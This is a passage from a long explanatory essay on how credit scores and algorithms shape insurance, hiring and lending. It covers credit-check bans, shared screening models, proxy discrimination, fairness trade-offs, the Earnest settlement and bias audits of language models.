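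The insurance penalty for a low credit score is about as large as the mortgage penalty. Blonz and colleagues found that homeowners with a score of 620 paid more each year than those with a score of 800, by about 0.4 percent of the mortgage balance in interest and another 0.4 percent in insurance. On a balance of $250,000, each penalty is about $1,000 a year, so a person who looks only at mortgage rates would miss about half of the extra cost that goes with a low score. These gaps may partly reflect other differences, such as how much people shop around.

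Homeowners can also keep paying the insurance penalty after their credit scores improve. Insurers mostly use credit information from when the homeowner took out the mortgage, and they do not adjust the price automatically, though the homeowner can ask for a new one.

### Whether prediction is enough

Car insurers began using credit scores in the early 1990s, and some drivers' premiums doubled. The dispute that followed lasted more than two decades. Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) traces it through more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from hearings and regulators' meetings.

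Insurers argued that a premium is fair if it matches their expected cost, and state insurance law largely used the same standard. Regulators at first doubted that credit scores predicted claims, but a series of statistical studies convinced most of them. They then asked why the scores worked, and insurers objected that nobody had ever required them to explain a correlation. One actuary told a Florida hearing that every rating factor would fail such a test, since past accidents do not cause future accidents either.

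The explanation mattered to regulators because they wanted to know whether people with low scores deserved to pay more. Insurers suggested that careless people neglect both their bills and their cars. Some regulators suggested instead that people with little money have lower scores and also file more claims, because they can't pay for a small repair themselves. Both explanations fit the correlation. At a House hearing in 2010, a congressman asked whether scores predicted accidents or only claims, and a witness replied that he or she knew of no study showing that scores predicted accidents.

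Kiviat found that policymakers treated accurate prediction as necessary but not sufficient. They were willing to let insurers charge irresponsible people more, but not people who had fallen ill or lost a job. Twenty-nine states adopted all or part of a model law that required insurers to make exceptions for events such as serious illness, divorce and unemployment. Outright bans mostly failed, since they would have taken discounts away from people with high scores. The public seems to reason similarly. Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* reports a national survey in which Americans considered some kinds of data much less fair to use than others, even when they had read that the data predicted claims or defaults.

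For home insurance, later evidence favors the regulators' explanation. Blonz and colleagues found more frequent claims in ZIP codes with lower average scores. Insurers also charged low scorers more for each dollar of predicted disaster damage, as they would if they expected these customers to claim more often for the same damage. Neglected maintenance does not seem to be the main reason, because most of the gap remained among houses less than 15 years old. The evidence is indirect because the claims data describe ZIP codes, not individual policyholders.

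The insurers' explanation may fit car insurance better. United Policyholders' *Insurers Say Data Shows Low Credit Scores Predict Risky Driver Behaviors* describes a 2024 paper from an insurance trade association that used data from tracking devices to argue that people with bad credit brake and accelerate harder. If that is right, it also weakens the case for using credit scores, because an insurer that can measure how someone drives has less need to guess from their credit report.

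### Landlords and employers

Landlords use credit scores to judge who will pay the rent. An applicant with a low score may have to leave a large deposit or be refused the apartment. Kiviat adds that utility companies use scores to predict who will pay on time, and hospitals use them to decide which debts to pursue. A credit report is more relevant to these decisions than to driving, since rent and utility bills are also regular payments. But landlords don't publish lists of the people they refuse, so the effect on renters is harder to measure than the effect on homeowners.

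Employers typically see a credit report rather than a score. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) cites a 2010 survey in which about 60 percent of employers checked the credit of some or all applicants. In a 2012 survey, 47 percent did. Most firms let candidates explain bad entries, much as department store credit managers once did.

Far fewer applicants remember a credit check. The campaign group Demos surveyed 997 low- and middle-income households with credit card debt in 2012, and about one in seven recalled an employer asking for permission to check their credit. One in ten unemployed respondents said they had learned that they had been denied a job because of their credit report. The true figure could be higher or lower, because some rejected applicants never learn the reason and others may wrongly blame their credit.

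Demos correctly objects that credit reports were never designed for choosing employees, but a measure designed for one purpose can be useful for another. A better test of whether credit reports help in hiring is what happens when employers can't use them.

### Banning credit checks in hiring

Washington State restricted employers' credit checks in 2007, and by 2018 eleven states had done so. Most of these laws exempt jobs that involve handling money or sensitive information. Their supporters wanted to break the cycle in which bad credit makes it harder to get a job and unemployment makes credit worse.

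The bans did help some of the people they were meant for. Friedberg and colleagues followed unemployed people who had recently had trouble paying for essentials. After a ban, these people found jobs at a rate about 28 percent higher than similar people in states without one. For an average spell of unemployment, this meant finding work about seven weeks sooner and earning an extra $3,700. The improvement appeared only among people looking for the kinds of work the bans covered.

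However, overall employment did not rise measurably. Friedberg and colleagues found little change among unemployed people without money troubles, but this group is larger, and they could not rule out small losses in it that would cancel the gains among people with money troubles. If employers fill the same number of jobs, a ban can only change who gets them.

Ballance, Clifford and Shoag found evidence of such a change in *No More Credit Score*. In neighborhoods with average scores below 620, employment rose by roughly 4 to 7 percent after a ban. In neighborhoods with averages between 630 and 650, it fell relative to other places. Near state borders, residents of low-score neighborhoods also became more likely to commute to a state with a ban, which makes it less likely that an unrelated improvement in their own neighborhoods explains the result.

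Employers seem to have replaced credit reports with other requirements. Ballance and colleagues studied 74 million online job advertisements and found that after a ban on employer credit checks, more of the jobs in low-score areas required a college degree or previous experience. These requirements can exclude young people and others who have clean credit reports but few qualifications.

In this study, employers' requests to Equifax fell by only 7 to 11 percent after the bans, which seems too little to explain such large changes in employment. The request data may understate the decline because they were noisy, came from one bureau and included exempt jobs. Even so, the direction of the employment effects is more certain than their size.

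Cortés, Glover and Tasci (2019), in *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, studied job advertisements instead of jobs. Advertisements for occupations covered by a ban fell by 5.5 percent relative to exempt occupations in the same county and to the same occupations nationwide. The version published in 2022 gives the same estimate. The decline was larger in counties with many subprime borrowers and in jobs that did not require a college education, which suggests that employers advertised less when they had little else to judge applicants by. But fewer advertisements do not necessarily mean fewer jobs, since some employers may have hired people who already worked elsewhere.

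Most troubling, Bartik and Nelson (2025) estimate in *Deleting a Signal* that the bans reduced the rate at which Black job seekers found work by 3 percentage points, and that newly hired Black workers became 4 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily. Ballance and colleagues similarly found that unemployment among Black people of prime working age rose by 1 percentage point relative to white people. Friedberg and colleagues had too few Black job seekers in their data to test this properly.

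Black Americans have lower credit scores on average, so lawmakers had reason to expect that a ban on employer credit checks would help Black job seekers. The study of financially distressed people is consistent with the studies of race, because most Black job seekers are not in severe financial distress, and a ban can help those who are while harming the rest.

### Why removing a signal can hurt

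One explanation is that employers who can't see individual records judge applicants by their group, as lenders in Chile seem to have done after the deletion. Ballance and colleagues use such a model to explain how a ban can harm a group even when the group has worse credit on average.

In the working-paper version of *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson show more generally that the effect of removing a piece of information depends on how precise it is compared with the information that remains. Removing credit reports can therefore harm one of two groups even when both are equally good at a job and have equally good credit.

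Suppose 60 percent of the applicants in each of two groups would do a job well. Credit reports correctly predict whether an applicant would do well for 70 percent of the applicants in each group. Interviews correctly predict this for 80 percent of applicants in group A but only 65 percent in group B, perhaps because the interviewers know less about group B's schools and previous employers. The employer hires anyone who is at least 75 percent likely to do well.

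In group A, a good interview raises an applicant's chance of doing well from 60 to 86 percent, which meets the employer's standard. In group B, it raises the chance to only 74 percent, just below the standard. If the group B applicant also has a good credit report, the chance rises to 87 percent.

| What the employer sees | Group A applicants hired | Group B applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and credit report | 36% | 31.5% |
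| Interview only | 56% | 0% |

With credit reports, the employer hires from both groups at similar rates. Without them, the employer hires more people from group A, because a bad report no longer cancels out a good interview, and nobody from group B. Real employers do not have such a sharp cutoff, so real effects are much smaller. The example also assumes that employers trust one group's interviews less than the other's. The law would forbid this if the groups were racial, although employers might do it without realizing.

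Bartik and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of errors in interviews and other screening tools is about 60 percent larger for Black applicants than for white ones. This would also explain why more Black workers lost their new jobs after the bans, since employers with worse information make more hires that don't work out.

A ban on credit scores in insurance had a different result. In June 2021, Washington State's insurance commissioner used an emergency rule to stop insurers from basing prices on credit. A court overturned the rule that October, and a second attempt failed in August 2022. Blonz and colleagues found that while the ban was in force, premiums for homeowners in the lowest fifth of scores fell by about $175 a year relative to the middle fifth, and premiums for the highest fifth rose by about $100. The ban removed about 70 percent of the premium gap, but the gap returned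 to its old size soon after the final court decision.

Washington's insurers did not manage to recreate the gap from other data. California, Massachusetts and Maryland, which banned the practice much earlier, also have much smaller gaps than other states. Insurance differs from hiring in two ways that probably matter. Mortgage lenders usually require homeowners to have insurance, so a ban mostly changes how customers share the cost and excludes few of them. The rule also let insurers replace the credit factor with a neutral one for everybody, whereas employers who lost credit reports still had to choose between applicants and could look for another way to do so.

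Any rule that forbids AI screening or one of its inputs raises the same question. If employers would then rely on interviews that work badly for some groups, the rule could harm those groups, even if the AI system rates them lower on average.

### One model for many employers

A credit report gives many firms the same facts, but each firm still decides how to interpret them. A vendor's AI model can supply the judgment as well as the facts. Workday, for example, sells screening tools to many employers and has faced a discrimination lawsuit over its hiring software.

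Suppose ten firms each reject half of their applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the firms decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is one half to the tenth power, or about 0.1 percent. If they use the same model with the same cutoff, every firm rejects the same 50 percent of applicants.

Each firm rejects half of its applicants in both cases, so its records look the same. An auditor who examines one firm at a time therefore can't detect the problem.

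Employers never decide independently, because they all look at the same qualifications. It is fine for ten firms to reject someone who can't do the job, but it is a problem when they all make the same mistakes. Suppose a recruiter wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants and a new model wrongly rejects only 10 percent. Two firms will both reject 4 percent of qualified applicants if they use recruiters whose mistakes are independent, but 10 percent if they share the model. Sharing the model therefore leaves more than twice as many qualified people without an offer, even though the model makes half as many mistakes as a recruiter.

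Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can suffer as well. Even if an algorithm is more accurate than the method any single firm used before, the firms may make worse hires overall once they all adopt it. After the first firm hires its top candidate, a second firm with the same ranking takes the next name, whereas an independent ranking might have found a good candidate whom the first firm had underrated.

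Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary rejection by one employer does limited harm, since the applicant can try others. If the same arbitrary rule governs a large part of the job market, the applicant has nowhere else to go, which they think makes the exclusion much harder to justify morally. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) began to measure this kind of repeated exclusion in *Picking on the Same Person*, and found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. When systems shared only an underlying general-purpose model, the results were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

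### Whether different models make different mistakes

Buying from different vendors may not solve this problem, because vendors may build their products on the same few general-purpose models, and even separate models can fail in similar ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found large correlations between language models, including in their mistakes, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They warn that employers who use such models may systematically screen out the same applicants. Their tests covered a limited range of tasks, and developers have since replaced many of the models, so the finding is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today.

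Correlated errors also matter when one model assesses another's work. Kim and colleagues point out that a model used as a judge may overrate other models because it fails to detect mistakes that it would make itself. A screening model might similarly give higher scores to résumés that applicants wrote with AI, which would help people who use the right tools without identifying better workers. Their warning is about evaluating models, so it is only indirect evidence about résumés.

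Models may also share biases against particular groups. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in language models make job applicants from some groups more likely than others to be rejected everywhere they apply.

This can happen even if the models disagree about individuals. Suppose ten firms use ten different models that make independent decisions, and each model rejects 50 percent of group A. If five of the models reject 40 percent of group B and the other five reject 60 percent, the biases roughly cancel, and about 0.1 percent of each group is rejected by all ten firms. But if all ten models reject 60 percent of group B, about 0.6 percent of its members are rejected by all ten. That is about six times the rate for group A, even though each firm rejects group B only 1.2 times as often.

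### How much firms' own choices help

The calculation that ten firms will shut out half of all applicants assumes that they use a shared model in the same way. In practice, one employer may ask for experience with customers and another for technical skill. Employers may also give the model different information about each applicant, set different cutoffs, or let a recruiter overrule it. The mixed results that Bommasani and colleagues found for shared general-purpose models show that such adaptation can make a difference.

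Some of these choices help much more than others. In every case in the table, the ten firms reject half of their applicants on average.

| How the ten firms decide | Applicants rejected everywhere |
|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 0.1% |
| Each follows the shared model for a random half of applicants and judges the rest independently | 2.8% |
| All use the same ranking, but their cutoffs reject between 30 and 70 percent | 30% |
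| All use the same ranking and the same cutoff | 50% |

Different cutoffs help people near the middle of the ranking, who can pass at the more lenient firms, but not the bottom 30 percent, who fail even at the most lenient one. Independent judgment helps far more because it changes how applicants rank. But even when firms ignore the model half the time, they shut out almost 30 times as many people as fully independent firms would.

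The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much employers' instructions and data change the ranking of applicants. It is weak if employers mostly use the same model to look for the same qualities and differ only in how selective they are. Researchers could test this by sending the same applications to many employers and counting how many applicants every employer rejects.

American lenders have long used a shared ranking of borrowers but set different cutoffs. People near the bottom can often still borrow, because some lenders accept high risk in exchange for high interest rates. Employers rarely offer a doubtful applicant the same job at a much lower wage, and minimum wage laws limit how far they could lower it. If employers shared a ranking of applicants, people at the bottom could therefore get no offers at all, rather than offers on worse terms.

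## Proxy discrimination

US law bars lenders from using race or sex in a credit score, and scorecards have left both out for decades. Scores still differ widely between groups, possibly because other variables serve as proxies for the missing traits. A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected characteristic, which is a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. ZIP codes and first names are familiar examples.

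By this definition, almost everything in a credit report is a proxy, because almost all of it differs on average between groups. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) uses a narrower definition, under which a company commits proxy discrimination when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others and is useful to the company at least partly for that reason.

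"Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data" gives the example of a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Its members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims by serving as a proxy for genetic information. Most of the customers who pay the higher price are Black, but membership is probably not a proxy for race here, because it would predict claims just as well if the model already took race into account. In general, a variable is a proxy for a protected trait if it stops being predictive once that trait is added to the model.

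### Four sources of an unequal result

Some companies choose a variable in order to discriminate. In redlining, financial firms refused to serve mostly Black areas and gave other reasons in public. Whether a variable is this kind of proxy depends on why the company uses it. In 1993 the Supreme Court considered a company accused of firing an employee because his pension was about to vest. The Court held that years of service are distinct from age, but that an employer who targeted people near vesting because it assumed they were old could be using pension status as a proxy for age.

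A variable can also stand in for a protected trait without anyone intending it, because the company may know only that the variable improves its predictions. Other variables, by contrast, predict the outcome equally well within every group but are more common in one group than another.

In a hypothetical city, borrowers belong to two equally large groups, A and B, and live in two neighborhoods. Group B makes up 80 percent of the borrowers on the north side and 20 percent of those on the south side. Borrowers who missed a bill last year default 30 percent of the time and everyone else defaults 5 percent of the time, whatever their group or neighborhood. But 60 percent of group B missed a bill, compared with 20 percent of group A.

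| Default rate among people who | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the north side | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Live on the south side | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Missed a bill | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Missed no bill | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A lender that has addresses but no payment records will find the north side riskier and charge more there. But within each group, default rates are the same in every neighborhood, so an address predicts default only because it indicates which group a borrower probably belongs to. A missed bill, by contrast, predicts default equally well in both groups.

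If the lender then buys payment records, the neighborhood adds nothing to its predictions and no longer acts as a proxy. But the average predicted risk moves from 13.2 to 10 percent for group A and from 16.8 to 20 percent for group B. Ending proxy discrimination has almost tripled the gap between the groups, from 3.6 percentage points to 10. It has also helped the 40 percent of group B who missed no bill, whose estimated risk falls from 12 or 18 percent to 5. This result will please people who object to proxies because they want each person judged on their own record, but not those who object because they want smaller gaps.

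The remaining source of unequal results is a biased record or a badly chosen outcome to predict. A model trained on past hiring decisions will copy the recruiters' prejudices however accurate it is, because its accuracy is measured by agreement with those decisions. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) suggests that something similar happened at Amazon, which had mostly hired men and scrapped a recruiting tool that was biased against women. Adding the protected trait to the model does not reveal this problem, since the error is in the outcomes the model learned to predict.

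### When better data removes a proxy

Prince and Schwarcz call cases like the neighborhood example indirect proxy discrimination. The protected trait is useful only because it correlates with something else that the company could measure but hasn't, so better data can fix the problem.

In other cases the trait itself causes the outcome. Almost everyone with the gene variant for Huntington's disease eventually develops the disease. If the law keeps an insurer from using genetic tests, its AI will predict better by finding substitutes, such as family history or visits to a support group's website, and more data will only improve the substitutes. A trait may also predict the outcome because it is linked to something that nobody can yet measure well. Prince and Schwarcz call this opaque proxy discrimination. For example, sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women drive more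 carefully than young men. Insurers that can't measure care well benefit from proxies for sex, though devices that record sudden stops may change this.

Race in credit seems to be mostly an opaque case. Income and wealth explain less than half of the Black-White gap in delinquency, and Bakker and colleagues estimated that a score using race would show a wider gap than current scores do. Race therefore helps predict repayment in ways current scores miss, though it presumably does not cause default. A model with enough data could improve its predictions by inferring race from other variables.

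Several kinds of proxy discrimination often occur together. Women live longer than men partly for biological reasons, partly because they smoke and drink less, and perhaps partly for social reasons that nobody has measured. A life insurer's model that inferred sex from first names would use all of these at once. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that the kinds are very hard to separate in a real model, though easy to separate in theory.

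### Why deleting race does not remove it

A model can recover a deleted trait by combining many weak clues. Suppose 10 percent of applicants belong to a minority, and a clue such as a type of phone contract is twice as common among them as among other applicants. An applicant with this clue has only an 18 percent chance of belonging to the minority, but an applicant with five independent clues of the same strength has a 78 percent chance. Real clues overlap, so each new one adds less than this, but a machine-learning model may have thousands of them.

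Gillis tested this on Boston-area mortgage applications, using mostly traditional items such as income and debt. Gillis predicted from the rest of each application whether the applicant was older than the local median and whether they were married. Given one applicant from each group, the predictions ranked the pair correctly 84 percent of the time for age and 90 percent for marital status, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A lender with data on shopping or phone use could probably do better.

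Removing race from a lender's data can even make a disadvantaged group look less creditworthy. Gillis describes a lender that uses college attendance as a sign of ability in a society where colleges discriminate against minority applicants. Not having attended college is then weaker evidence of low ability for minority borrowers than for others, but a lender that can't see race can't adjust for the difference.

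For example, suppose half of each group has high ability. Colleges admit 80 percent of high-ability majority applicants and 20 percent of other majority applicants, but only 40 and 10 percent of the corresponding minority applicants. Among people without a degree, 20 percent of the majority and 40 percent of the minority then have high ability. If the minority is a tenth of the population, a model that doesn't use race estimates a 23 percent chance of high ability for everyone without a degree. This is close to right for the majority but far too low for the minority. A model that includes race can correct the error.

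### The case against policing inputs

Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that regulators can prevent discrimination by controlling a model's inputs. Lawmakers who find that deleting race is not enough often want to delete its proxies too. One model bill would have banned any data point, or combination of data points, that is highly correlated with race or other protected traits.

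Gillis simulated a lender that used real mortgage applications to predict default. Removing race and the ten variables most closely correlated with it reduced the difference in median predicted risk between white and nonwhite borrowers, but did not eliminate it. Part of the reduction occurred only because the model, with fewer variables, could distinguish less between any two borrowers, which moved everyone's predicted risk closer to the average.

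A stricter rule would allow only variables on an approved list. Gillis objects that the obvious candidates, income and the traditional credit score, are themselves biased. Income can be a "biased world" input. If employers discriminate against women, a woman's lower income is measured correctly but results from unfair treatment. The credit score can reflect "biased measurement" because it counts mortgage payments but traditionally not rent, so it misses many tenants who have paid reliably. New data could correct the measurement, but an approved list might exclude that data. Gillis cites a lender whose algorithm, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model and charged average rates 16 percent lower.

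Gillis proposes that regulators test the results of a lender's model instead. Gillis's argument is strongest where it claims that deletion does not work, because the findings on age and marital status come from real applications. The default rates in the simulation are less reliable. Gillis derived them from lenders' decisions to refuse applicants and adjusted them to match published default statistics, so they may reflect the lenders' own biases.

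Rules about inputs still have some use because they are easy to check and they stop the crudest form of deliberate discrimination, in which a lender knowingly uses a proxy. Testing results is harder, partly because people disagree about which results to compare.

### A score that is fair and unfair at once

The disagreement is partly mathematical. For example, a score might sort applicants into a low-risk band, where 10 percent default, and a high-risk band, where 50 percent default. The score is calibrated, so these rates are the same in groups A and B. Overall, 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B default, so 25 percent of group A and 75 percent of group B must be in the high-risk band, and the lender refuses everyone in that band.

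| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In the low-risk band | 750 | 250 |
| In the high-risk band | 250 | 750 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay, but refused | 125 | 375 |
| Share of good payers refused | 15.6% | 62.5% |

The lender treats people with the same risk in the same way, but a reliable member of group B can still correctly object that it turns away most reliable applicants from group B and very few from group A. This can happen even if no variable in the score is a proxy for group membership.

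The lender could refuse the same share of good payers in both groups by approving three-quarters of group B's high-risk applicants and none of group A's. Half of the newly approved people would default, and the lender would be treating people with the same estimated risk differently because of their group. It could also equalize the shares by refusing more than half of group A's low-risk applicants, but that would help nobody.

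In general, a calibrated score can't also have equal error rates in both groups unless the groups default at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. But better information can greatly reduce the conflict. If the lender could split each group's high-risk band into equal halves with default rates of 20 and 80 percent, and refused only the riskier half, it would turn away 3.1 percent of group A's good payers and 12.5 percent of group B's. The gap would fall from 47 percentage points to about 9 without any special rule for either group.

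When credit files contain too little information for a lender to tell good payers from bad ones, most of the harm falls on good payers in the group with more defaults, so the quality of the data matters a great deal.

### Machine learning in lending

Better statistical methods might therefore help disadvantaged groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) tested this by predicting default on American mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. A machine-learning model can improve on a traditional one through flexibility, which lets it find patterns that a simple formula misses, such as a level of debt that is dangerous only for people with low incomes. It can also use what the paper calls triangulation, inferring an excluded trait such as race from the other data.

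Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the change to machine learning. When the researchers put the predictions into a simple model of the mortgage market, interest rates became more unequal both between and within groups, and the flexibility of machine learning accounted for most of the change. If that is right, a regulator who prevented every model from reconstructing race would leave most of the new inequality in place. The same effect appeared in the neighborhood example, where payment records removed the proxy and widened the gap.

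A lender can avoid a wider gap by changing how it trains the model. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Of the lender's borrowers, 15.2 percent defaulted within a year. The models did not use sensitive attributes. The table shows how well two of them ranked borrowers (guessing scores 50 percent). It also shows how often they approved a marginalized subgroup, defined by ethnicity and social position, relative to the comparison group.

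| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Subgroup's approval rate relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.4% | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 79.2% | 0.58 |

The more powerful model was more accurate but treated the groups less equally. Even under the simple model, creditworthy members of the subgroup were 16.5 percentage points less likely to be approved than creditworthy people outside it.

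Alcarva then tried ways to correct this. One, called reweighing, gives more weight in training to some past cases, typically those that go against the pattern linking the group to bad outcomes. It raised the approval ratio to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Another, called adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's output and penalizes the first model when the prediction is right. It raised the ratio to 0.84 with an accuracy of 76.5 percent, so the resulting model was more accurate than the ordinary logistic regression and its approval rates were much more equal.

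These results suggest that a lender replacing an old scorecard with machine learning could give up a little of the gain in accuracy and end up with a smaller gap than before. But the accuracy figure covers all applicants, and a small subgroup has little influence on it, so a one-point drop overall could accompany a larger rise in defaults among newly approved applicants. The arithmetic of the two risk bands also applies to the corrected models, so a model that approves groups at more similar rates may no longer be calibrated for each group. And both methods require the developer to know which group past applicants belonged to, so a lender that has deleted this information can't use them.

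### Prices that do not reflect risk

Some disparities have nothing to do with predicting default. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examines mortgages that lenders sold through the government-sponsored companies or that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured. Gillis explains that the study uses these loans because the lender does not bear the risk of default, so a difference in price between similar borrowers can't reflect a prediction about repayment.

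Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers with equivalent risk, especially in neighborhoods with large minority populations. Bartlett and colleagues estimated the total cost at more than $450 million a year. The 2019 draft of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* put the average difference on home purchase loans at 0.079 percentage points, or just under $200 a year on a balance of $250,000.

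Automation seems to have reduced unequal refusals more reliably than unequal prices. Online lenders, which rely on software rather than meetings with loan officers, had price gaps similar to those of other lenders on loans sold through the government-sponsored companies. Their gaps were smaller on FHA loans made between 2009 and 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. The draft also reported that online lenders did not discriminate in approvals, while lenders as a whole rejected at least 740,000 minority applications because of discrimination between 2009 and 2015.

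A plausible reason is that price-setting software can be designed to predict more than repayment. Prince and Schwarcz point out that a company may also want to predict how customers react to a price. If minority borrowers have fewer lenders nearby or compare fewer offers, a model built to identify people who will accept a higher rate will tend to select them, even without data on race. The price gap is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

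### The Earnest settlement

A settlement in Massachusetts shows how several of these problems can occur at one company. In July 2025, Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, agreed to pay $2.5 million to resolve allegations of unfair lending, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations and did not admit to breaking the law.

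The best-known allegation concerns the Cohort Default Rate, which the US Department of Education publishes for each college, based on how many of its former students default on their loans. According to *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, the company's refinancing model scored applicants partly on their college's rate until September 2017. Applicants from colleges with high rates got lower scores, and therefore worse terms or a refusal, whatever their own record. The Attorney General alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

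Nobody alleged that Earnest chose the variable in order to discriminate. It is harder to tell whether the variable was a stand-in for race or a real predictor that happened to differ by race. A college's default rate may partly reflect the value of its degrees, which affects any graduate's ability to repay. It may also be high because the college admits many students from poor families, in which case it is little help in predicting whether a graduate who now has a good salary will repay. One could test this by checking whether the rate still predicted default among applicants of the same race with similar incomes. The settlement contains no such analysis and no figure for the size of the disparity.

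The model with the college variable was a scorecard, although the press release describes the case as one about AI. People at Earnest chose the model's variables and weights because they expected them to predict default, and a lender in the 1960s could have built the same model.

The allegations about a later model are closer to the concern about machine learning. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could overrule the scorecard on approvals and prices. They had a five-page list of factors but no written rule for weighing them. One underwriter might give a better rate to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Underwriters discussed their own biases in internal messages. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate these earlier decisions. If so, Earnest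 derived a fixed rule from inconsistent human judgments.

Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders. It allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact, though comparing approval rates by group might have exposed the problem with the college variable years earlier.

The settlement combines the two approaches that Gillis contrasts. Earnest may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in any model, which is a rule about inputs. It must also test its models for unfair results every year and keep a record of each model's data, predictions and loan outcomes. The testing will probably matter more, because a new model could recover much of the same information from an applicant's degree, address and employer, and only comparing results would show this. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI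 underwriting models* (2025) calls the case one of the first in which a state acted against a company over an algorithm with an allegedly discriminatory effect.

### What a general-purpose model can infer

A conventional lending model can use a proxy only if somebody puts it in the data. A general-purpose model usually receives whole documents, which contain many possible proxies. Its training text links first names to sex and ethnicity, streets to income, and turns of phrase to age and education. An applicant's cover letter can therefore carry information about race or sex that the employer never asked for.

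Gillis notes that an algorithm trained to predict default uses race only if it improves the prediction, which at least rules out purely arbitrary prejudice. A general-purpose model that follows written instructions lacks this safeguard because it has not been trained on the lender's repayment records. A variable can affect its recommendation through an association in its training text, even if the variable predicts nothing about this lender's borrowers and so is not, in Prince and Schwarcz's terms, useful to the company.

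Researchers look for such effects by giving a model two versions of the same application that differ only in a clue about the protected trait. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this with real mortgage applications from five states, each from a neighborhood with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. To make the second version, they replaced the neighborhood's details with those of a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level, and left the applicant's finances unchanged. They submitted the resulting 8,373 pairs to four small open models.

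| Model | State and group combinations with significantly more denials for minority neighborhoods | Example of a gap in denial rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 15 | 54.7% against 34.0% (Hispanic, New York) |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 of 15 | 50.4% against 37.3% (Hispanic, New York) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 15 | 68.7% against 62.5% (Black, New York) |
| Mistral-7B | 2 of 15 | 49.8% against 47.5% (Black, Illinois) |

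The models differed more than one would expect from general claims about "AI bias". Given the same inputs, one model denied applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York over 20 percentage points more often, while another showed almost no difference anywhere. The gap persisted in the finance version of Llama despite its extra training on financial text.

Approval rates also may not capture all of the difference. When Mistral-7B denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for denying the one from the minority neighborhood, and the difference was significant in 12 of the 15 combinations. In one case, the finance model instead gave fewer reasons for Asian neighborhoods in New York.

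The researchers tried to make the models fairer with a general instruction against discrimination, an explicit order to ignore the neighborhood's population, and a prompt that cast the model as a fair-lending examiner. None of these consistently reduced the disparities, and some made them worse.

These results provide little evidence of how a bank's system would behave today. Three of the four models date from 2024, the finance model is a later adaptation of one of them, and all four are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The prompt stated the neighborhood's minority share as a percentage, so the models did not have to infer it, and a careful lender would leave that figure out. Every application had been denied by a real lender, so the test covers weak or borderline cases, where a small influence is most likely to change the decision. The audit shows that a model can react strongly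 to a neighborhood's racial makeup, but it does not measure how often this happens in practice.

Agarwal and colleagues describe two earlier lending audits that explicitly stated the applicant's race. One, by Bowen and colleagues, gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 applications based on 1,000 real ones and found racial disparities in its decisions. The other, by Cook and Kazinnik, found disparities larger than those in historical lending. Both audits are now of historical interest, because developers have replaced the models they tested and lenders rarely state an applicant's race in a prompt.

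*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a subtler test, in which a model must approve or deny a mortgage and some applicants have names associated with Black Americans. The test records both the decision and the margin by which the model favored approval over denial. A name might reduce this margin without changing the decision for an applicant with an excellent credit score, but change the decision for someone near the cutoff. An audit that checked only the decisions for strong applicants would miss this effect.

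In hiring, the bias can run the other way. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how several commercial and open models screen résumés. In simple tests with an instruction against bias, the models showed little difference between groups. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company description and a demand to select only the best candidates, the models favored Black over white applicants and women over men. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the direction of the bias could change again with the next version.

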